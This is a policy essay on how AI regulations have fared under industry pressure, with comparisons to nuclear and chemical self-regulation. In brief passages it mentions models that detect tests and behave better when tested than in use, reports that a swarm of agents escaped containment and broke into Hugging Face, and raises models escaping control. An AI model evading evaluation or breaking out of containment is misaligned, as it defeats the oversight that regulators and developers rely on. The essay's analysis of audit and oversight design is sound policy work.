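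They also describe *corrosive capture*, in which companies get a rule or its enforcement relaxed. Repealing such a rule would finish what the companies began. Stigler and many of his followers treated capture as a reason to deregulate, which makes sense mainly when the captured rule keeps out competitors.

A regulator may be captured even when an accuser fails to prove it by this standard, because companies rarely leave a written record of their intentions. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and observes that probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss themselves consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, the closest case, but even there they find the proof incomplete.

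### Why some rules held

| Rule | Who checked compliance | Who checked the checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of the 737 MAX | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | FAA experts, whose managers sometimes overruled them | A fatal flaw got through |
| European limits on car emissions | Laboratory tests that carmakers could prepare for | At first, no official measured cars on the road | About 65 percent of the gains were false |
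| Supervision of state-chartered banks | State and federal examiners in turn | The next examiner | Federal examiners downgraded twice as often |
| Workplace safety in California | Government inspectors, sometimes at random | Not part of the study | 9 percent fewer injuries after an inspection |
| Pollution limits in Gujarat, old system | Auditors whom the plants chose and paid | Nobody routinely | Auditors reported emissions just below the limit |
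| Pollution limits in Gujarat, new system | Randomly assigned auditors with a fixed fee | Engineers who repeated some readings | False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent |

Rules worked better when the person checking did not depend on the company for work or promotion, and when someone else might check the same facts again. The wording of the rules explains less of the difference, because both groups of plants in Gujarat faced the same pollution limits, and state and federal examiners applied the same banking rules. Consequences also mattered, since Volkswagen confessed only when it stood to lose access to the American market.

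The Gujarat trial is the most useful of these cases for designing AI audits, such as the yearly audit that Illinois will require. A public body could randomly assign auditors to developers and pay them from a fee on every large developer. But few organisations can test a frontier model properly, and many of them want work from the same few companies, so random assignment alone wouldn't make them independent. Auditors in Gujarat could also compare a chimney reading with a legal limit, but nobody has an equivalent reading for the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon. A second team could confirm that the first had run its tests honestly, but not that the tests measured that risk.

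The lesson from car emissions applies more easily to AI. Developers can tune a model to a known test, much as carmakers prepared their cars. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so a model might behave better in tests than in use even if nobody had designed it to. Monitoring models after release is the equivalent of measuring cars' emissions on the road. This would catch common faults but could miss rare ones. Unlike a car that pollutes on every journey, a model could behave well millions of times before it contributed to a disaster.

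Boeing, like an AI developer, knows far more about its product than its regulator does. California's law delegates even more than the FAA did, because each large developer sets its own risk thresholds as well as running its own tests. After a crash, however, everyone knew which aircraft to ground. An AI developer's mistake might be much harder to trace, and if the developer had already published the model's weights, other people could keep running the model.

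The bank and workplace studies are harder to apply to AI because both drew on many similar organisations and on outcomes common enough to count. With only a few frontier developers, a regulator couldn't detect a 9 percent improvement, and it can't wait for enough catastrophes to compare. It could still inspect developers at random times, or have two agencies take turns examining the same company. Either would require staff who understand frontier models, and managers who don't overrule them when the company complains.

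## How AI rules have fared under pressure

AI rules are too new for researchers to measure their effect on accidents the way they did for workplace inspections in California. But anyone can compare what a rule's sponsors first proposed with what became law and what still binds companies.

Whether AI rules have weakened depends on what they are compared with. A law can be much weaker than the original bill and still require more than the law did a year earlier. The erosion argument holds that competition weakens any rule or makes it ineffective. It therefore predicts not only hard bargaining over new laws, but also that existing rules will be cut back or that companies will escape them.

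### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first American reporting rule for frontier models. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected it from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. It set no minimum level of safety. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

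This is the clearest case of an AI rule that disappeared. The Republican platform had promised the repeal, arguing that the order hindered innovation. The order was unusually easy to remove because a president can cancel an executive order alone, while repealing a statute takes a legislative vote. One part of it survived, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which California, New York and Illinois all later used.

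### What California gave up

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that went much further than the federal order. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Wiener had already dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of the changes, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

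Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Illinois SB 315 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
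| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | None | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the maximum penalty for a first serious violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. The most important loss was SB 1047's ban on release, under which a court could have decided that a model was too dangerous. SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow its own framework.

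Companies' opposition presumably contributed to this, but so did the experts' recommendation to start with transparency. Because SB 1047 never became law, California went from having no frontier safety law to having one. The episode is therefore evidence that industry can narrow a proposal, but not that it can prevent legislation altogether.

### New York, Colorado and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which similarly banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent and aligned most of the text with California's law. They kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

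Colorado's retreat went further. Its 2024 AI Act covered decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, rather than frontier models. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the effects of their systems. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department sued. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notice. The original law never took effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits don't fully explain the retreat, because Polis had expressed reservations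 when he signed the original law.

Illinois, by contrast, added a requirement even after the federal government had begun threatening states that regulated AI. Its legislators followed the California and New York template but restored the yearly audit that California's SB 53 lacks. If states were competing to attract developers with lax rules, we would expect Illinois's rules to be no stricter than California's.

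An audit can still become a formality when the company chooses and pays the auditor, as the trial in Gujarat showed. Utah legislators are discussing this problem as they consider mandatory audits, according to remarks by state representative Doug Fiefia that Keith reported in December 2026. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, replied that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure.

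### Washington's attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates senators' support for state regulation. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. By September he was saying that the idea was "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*).

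President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The administration argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold the country back against China, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Governors of both parties objected, including Florida's Ron DeSantis, a Republican, who said an executive order couldn't block states.

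In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state AI laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The proposal is not a statute, and its legal force is doubtful.

Still, a threat can work without legal force. Fiefia's frontier AI bill in Utah cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Defying the White House evidently didn't end Fiefia's career, since he then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

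Industry has had mixed results in the states too. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act and a federal minimum

A federal law could settle the matter, and the leading bill has become more favorable to the states. It grew out of a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that the transparency and audit duties would also have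 expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that business software and technology associations supported the draft, while consumer groups and the main American trade union federation attacked its preemption clause. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze.

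In July, the sponsors put the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the three areas at the core of the state frontier laws: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office said the laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", as Saxena (2026) put it in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

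On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaced this bar with "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

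A federal law that set only a minimum standard would leave stronger state laws in place, but someone would have to decide which law is stronger. California's law protects whistleblowers and New York's doesn't, for example, but New York's requires faster incident reports. A court could reasonably find either law more protective, depending on whether it compared them clause by clause or as a whole.

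The full text of the revised bill is not yet public, and no version has become law. Democrats will control both houses in January, but they have 56 of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. The president would also have to sign the bill. None of the three speakers at the December event that Keith covered expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

### The White House Accord

For now, the main federal safety measure is the voluntary White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump in September 2026. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

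Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

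On paper, the accord is stricter than California's law, which requires no outside audit. But it provides no way to punish a company that ignores it. It also sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose the evaluator and tests that suit it. The signatories promise to meet regularly to agree on standards.

The accord repealed nothing, so it didn't weaken existing rules. Its effect depends on what Congress does next. Companies that have hired auditors and set up board committees would spend less to comply with a law requiring both, and might oppose it less. But they could also cite the accord as proof that no law is needed.

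### Delay and enforcement in Europe

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament wanted to add them after ChatGPT appeared, but in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct instead. Companies also lobbied hard. Two experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. The final Act still imposed binding duties for general-purpose models, making it much stronger on this point than the first proposal.

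The pressure then shifted to the timetable. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the duties for both general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices.

They got part of what they wanted when the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The National Law Review reported that the duties will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. These are delays of 16 months and a year. The official reason was that the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. Starting in December 2026, the package also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

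The companies got no pause in the duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In a single week, the EU postponed one set of AI rules and began enforcing another. The delay weakens the Act, because people who apply for jobs in 2027 will lack protections it had promised them. But the EU left in place the rules that bind frontier developers, who are supposed to be the hardest companies to regulate. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how willing it is to use them.

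### Money in the midterm elections

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the next American rules. The two largest AI groups in the November 2026 elections wanted opposite things, and both got much of their money from people who profit from AI.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Known funders | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm ($50 million together); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife ($25 million) | Anthropic (at least $40 million); its chief executive, Dario Amodei; other supporters of AI safety |
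| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit, and the contributions listed with amounts come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The $63 million is Public First's own count, while NDTV Profit gives no source for the $54 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million before the election. That total includes donations to both sides, so it doesn't measure how much the industry spent against regulation.

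Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First, at 85 percent to 59 percent, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Winning also didn't guarantee that a candidate would agree with the group. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

Leading the Future's best-known victory was over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The group spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can't explain the result. The race also hurt the group, because Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

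Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI Act, to the House. Two thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, so candidates had reason to favour regulation regardless of who paid for advertisements.

Stigler's theory predicts that a concentrated industry will outspend a dispersed public. The industry did so in these elections, but it was divided. The side that wants less regulation has one lasting advantage. A new law has to pass every stage of the legislative process, so that side can block it by winning at just one.

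### What two studies of capture can prove

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered. Experts most often named agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. Lobbying and other advocacy came next (13), followed by influence through academic research (10) and control of information (9).

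Most of the experts feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars. This is some evidence against the theory that frontier developers want strict rules to keep out startups.

Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured by industry, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it was. The study shows what informed people believed the industry was trying to do, but it can't show that any attempt changed a law. It also took place before general-purpose AI rules were being enforced in the United States, Britain or the EU. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and it's hard to say that a policy departs from the public interest without some agreement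 on what that interest requires.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that policymakers and the public should treat regulatory capture as an emergency. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture from earlier research and press reports, then looked for them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances.

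The most common categories were influence over how people talk about AI and "elusion of law", as Birhane and colleagues call it. Elusion includes both violations and contentious interpretations of copyright, privacy, antitrust and labour law. A company that defends a doubtful reading of copyright law in court could therefore add to the count even if the judge later accepted that reading. The most frequent justification for capture in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, which is sometimes true.

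A count of this kind shows that certain tactics and arguments are common in news about AI, but not how often they succeed. Journalists are also more likely to report a lobbying scandal than an official who ignored a lobbyist. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, someone would have to trace a particular rule from draft to final text. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* acknowledges that the study can't establish a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

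So neither study settles whether industry captured any of the rules in this section. Colorado would be a good case to study, because a company sued and the law changed soon afterwards. But a researcher would have to separate the lawsuit's effects from those of the governor's doubts and federal threats.

### Chips that reach China anyway

American controls on AI chips are the clearest test of evasion, because the rivals they target never accepted them and gain a great deal by evading them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. The controls are meant to slow a competitor rather than make it careful, so they aren't safety rules in the usual sense.

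Evasion began almost at once. Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, designed chips for China that fell just below the legal limits, and the government tightened the limits a year later. Smugglers bought restricted chips through companies in other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, but said the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in three months of 2025.

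Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed only in November 2026, four years after the first controls.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, shows how slow enforcement can be. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them. The lawyers' intervention looks suspicious, but Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and referring a case to prosecutors can also mean taking it more seriously.

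Meanwhile, the government was weakening the controls itself. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records show that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, about six times the middle estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If the sales had gone ahead, they would have done far more than smuggling to defeat the original purpose of the controls.

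The licences are also hard to reconcile with the view that rivalry between countries explains why rules weaken, because a government concerned only with beating China would not have approved these sales. Nvidia's commercial interest explains the decision better.

The controls have had some effect despite the evasion. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Smuggled and rented chips are also more expensive and harder to get than legal ones would be. The controls look insufficient but not futile, and they would have achieved more if the government had closed the rental loophole earlier.

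A developer that sells openly in California or Europe has revenue and staff there that a regulator can reach, which a smuggler does not. But inspectors can't count skipped safety tests the way they can count chips.

### Which cases fit the erosion argument

The revoked executive order, Colorado's replacement law, the cuts to New York's penalties, the delay in Europe, the H200 licences and the persistence of the rental loophole all fit the erosion argument. In several of these cases, companies or officials openly gave competition as the reason.

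Illinois's audit requirement and the EU's new enforcement powers are the strongest evidence against the argument that competition is bound to erode AI rules. If that were true, a rule should not have gained an audit requirement as it spread from state to state. The Senate's vote and the FRONTIER Act's turn towards a federal minimum are weaker evidence, since the vote only preserved the states' existing powers and the Act is still a proposal.

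SB 53 could support either side, because it is weaker than SB 1047 but stronger than the law in force in 2024. The White House Accord is also hard to classify, because there was no binding rule for it to weaken.

Most of the weakening happened before the rules took effect. Colorado rewrote a law that had never applied, New York amended its act more than nine months before the start date, and the EU postponed duties that were about to begin. The two clear exceptions, the 2023 order and the chip controls, were executive measures that a president could change without a vote in Congress. California's statute and the European duties for general-purpose models are the main frontier rules to have taken effect, and both are still in place.

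Legislators may find it easier to change a rule before companies have spent money complying and before anyone relies on it. If so, an AI law is most vulnerable between its passage and its start date, and a long gap gives opponents more time. But both surviving rules are less than two years old, and neither has yet forced a company to withhold a valuable model while a rival released one.

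## Whether safety culture survives competition

People who would rather rely on culture than on law have to show that culture can also restrain a company when a rival goes ahead, because a norm is harder to follow once it costs money and a competitor ignores it.

Supporters of peer regulation usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American power companies set it up in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect one another's nuclear plants.

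### How INPO inspects its members

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other power companies for that inspection alone. The team spent two weeks at the plant, watching crews handle simulated emergencies and examining how managers found and corrected mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

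INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 power companies in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

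INPO keeps the grades from the public. Secrecy probably makes executives more willing to admit problems, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the inspectors are too lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

INPO also shares what one plant learns with the others. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had essentially the same failure. A supervisor there diagnosed it and prevented any damage, according to Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, but nobody told the rest of the industry. INPO now posts such lessons on a private website, with the plant's name removed.

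INPO's methods have changed since the commission studied them. Robert Willard, its chief executive, said at a conference session in March 2026 that INPO now monitors plants continuously instead of assessing them every couple of years. He also admitted that INPO had not been very open with the federal regulator, the NRC, 13 years earlier, but said it had become much more so (transcript, NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026).

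### The law behind the peer pressure

No law requires a power company to join INPO, but a company that left might have to close its reactors. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company, provides it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. It charges lower premiums to sites with good INPO grades. If a member left INPO, the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing the company's cover, and without it the company couldn't legally run a reactor.

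Power companies also share the cost of one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of each site buys $500 million of insurance against harm to the public. If an accident does more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.58 billion for an accident at another company's plant. It would pay in instalments of no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). In a blog essay on AI insurance, Aashish Reddy argues that this arrangement gave every operator a stake in the safety of the others.

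The threat of shared liability may matter less than it seems. No accident has done enough damage to exhaust the first layer of insurance, so no owner has yet paid for another's mistake. Even Three Mile Island cost the insurers only about $71 million, roughly half of what they had available. The act also limits what the industry owes, which weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

Power companies probably feared public opinion more. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts 97 cancelled American plants and billions of dollars in lost capital. In 2010 Michael Morris, then chairman of a large power company, told Claims Journal that the industry knew "we sink or swim together".

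In the case that made its reputation, INPO also needed the regulator to make managers act. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and sent the company letters, but the response still did not satisfy it. Its concerns led the NRC to order the plant to close. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, which helped to remove several top executives in 1988.

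### What INPO achieved

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time. Claims Journal reported that by 2010 the figure had been above 90 percent for three years. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and *Changing Business as Usual* puts the industry's rate of collective radiation accidents at a sixth of its level in the 1980s. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of these changes, describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

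It's hard to confirm that INPO caused the improvement. Every American company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The law also became stricter at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes new requirements for evacuation plans, harsher penalties and the NRC's hiring of 146 inspectors. Devanney thinks the NRC could disappear without plants getting any worse. But he grants that much of the rise in running time during the 1980s came from demand catching up with an oversupply of plants.

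The 1990s give INPO some support. Congress threatened the NRC's budget, and by the end of the decade the agency was imposing far fewer fines. Plants still went on to run for more of the time than ever, which suggests that fear of fines wasn't the only thing keeping standards up. The Nation argues that safety did decline, and cites an investigation of 14 near-misses at American plants in 2010. Running time can't settle the disagreement, because a plant can run well until the day of an accident.

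INPO had an advantage because much of its advice made money. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to INPO executive Jeff Place (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*), so a plant that prevents such shutdowns is both safer and more profitable. The law seems to have been behind much of the unprofitable safety work. The Nation cites a 1995 study that found the stricter regime after the accident had eliminated more than 90 percent of the profits owners could expect from their existing plants.

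Power companies also hardly competed with one another. A company in Georgia that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to one in Pennsylvania. Ellis, who had run INPO, gave this as one reason other industries would find its approach hard to copy, along with nearly identical technology and an absence of trade secrets. He also called self-regulation "not sufficient". INPO is therefore good evidence that peer pressure can raise standards when a regulator backs it, but much weaker evidence that it can do so among companies in a race, where a month's delay can mean losing the lead.

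### New reactor companies and fewer inspections

The nuclear industry may soon provide a harder test, because startups are entering it. Camacho reported that in April 2026, Natura Resources was the only one of nine companies in a US Department of Energy pilot programme for new reactors that belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully.

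The startups may have good reasons to wait. INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and many would-be developers have only designs on paper. INPO had also signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and begun talking to another five, so the low number doesn't mean that all the others have refused. But Scott Morris, a former NRC official, expected newcomers to see INPO as red tape because they haven't experienced its benefits. A company with no operating plant also has less to lose when someone else's accident turns the public against nuclear power.

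Meanwhile, the regulator has used the industry's good record as a reason to inspect less. In March 2026 the NRC adopted changes that, together with others already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. It cited the industry's improved performance, new technology, and instructions from Congress and the president, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that resources for security inspections fell by half. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has said that INPO's work is part of why he is confident in the changes.

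An NRC employee defended the inspections to CNN, saying, "We have found stuff the plants did not find" (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). The inspectors who work full-time at each plant will stay. But in September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to Nieh questioning whether the NRC had studied the combined effect of this change and its many others, including 27 new rulemakings.

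The cuts apply to existing plants, whose owners all belong to INPO, so the startups' reluctance doesn't directly undermine the NRC's reasoning. But nobody knows how much of the good record depended on the inspections the agency is now cutting. If plants perform just as well without them, that will be some evidence that the industry's culture is strong. However, serious reactor accidents are so rare that even ten years without one would be weak evidence.

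### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with *Responsible Care*, a set of principles on health, safety and the environment that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. The association could expel a company that ignored the principles, but in the early years it mostly relied on companies to assess themselves. It had no inspectors like those of INPO, which the nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island.

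*Changing Business as Usual* quotes research that attributes the programme's success to executives from leading companies informally pressing the others at industry meetings. Pollution measurements suggest the programme was less successful.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed about 3,600 American factories from 1987 to 1996. They compared the toxic emissions each factory had to report by law with the normal level for its size and industry. Factories whose owners had joined Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme, improved more slowly than the others. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to make work without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its requirements.

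The comparison could mislead if the companies that joined had harder problems to begin with. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of membership from the effect of existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They studied more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9 percent. Pollution from all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so such an increase would cancel nearly four years of progress.

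Yet in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that the programme reduced its members' accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or around 69 percent.

The companies' own interests might explain the difference. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment and stops production, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Neither study tested this explanation, and both estimates depend on how well the researchers accounted for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, which may have made the programme more effective. If companies' interests do explain the difference, AI companies' norms should work better against failures that embarrass the company or annoy its customers than against risks that fall on everyone else.

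Voluntary programmes have also failed where they took the place of regulation. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. Its chairman ended the scheme in 2008, after some of the banks misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed". American power companies opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and followed a voluntary plan instead, and the federal environmental regulator held off regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. *Changing Business as Usual* uses both cases to argue that self-policing can supplement government but can't replace it, though neither case proves that a regulator would have prevented the disaster.

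### Whether surveys of safety predict accidents

If outsiders could measure a company's safety culture, they might be able to tell whether competition had damaged it before an accident happened. Psychologists measure something close to it, called *safety climate*, by asking employees how seriously their organisation takes safety. Jeremy Beus, Stephanie Payne and colleagues combined earlier studies of safety climate in a meta-analysis, *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010).

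Workplaces with a better safety climate had fewer injuries, and the most reliable predictor of injuries was whether employees thought managers were committed to safety. However, past injuries predicted the climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. Employees who have just seen a colleague get hurt will think less of their employer's attitude to safety, so part of the correlation comes from injuries worsening the climate. The climate also became a weaker predictor when researchers counted injuries over a longer period.

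A company can have a low injury rate and still be unprepared for a disaster. In March 2010 researchers surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon and judged the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". Five weeks later it exploded and 11 people died. A warning in the survey was that 46 percent of respondents thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

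BP, the company in charge of the well, said its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. In the same period it had demanded budget cuts of 25 percent at its Texas City refinery. In 2005, as it sought another 25 percent, an explosion there killed 15 people. Investigators found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded the prevention of everyday injuries while neglecting the upkeep of dangerous equipment. An engineer who had worked on a BP platform told the Deepwater Horizon commission that nobody there was ever asked to cut corners, but that pressure to reduce costs often led people to do so.

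AI companies could make BP's mistake by tracking how often their models give offensive or harmful answers. A company might reduce that rate every year and still be unprepared for a model that escapes its control.

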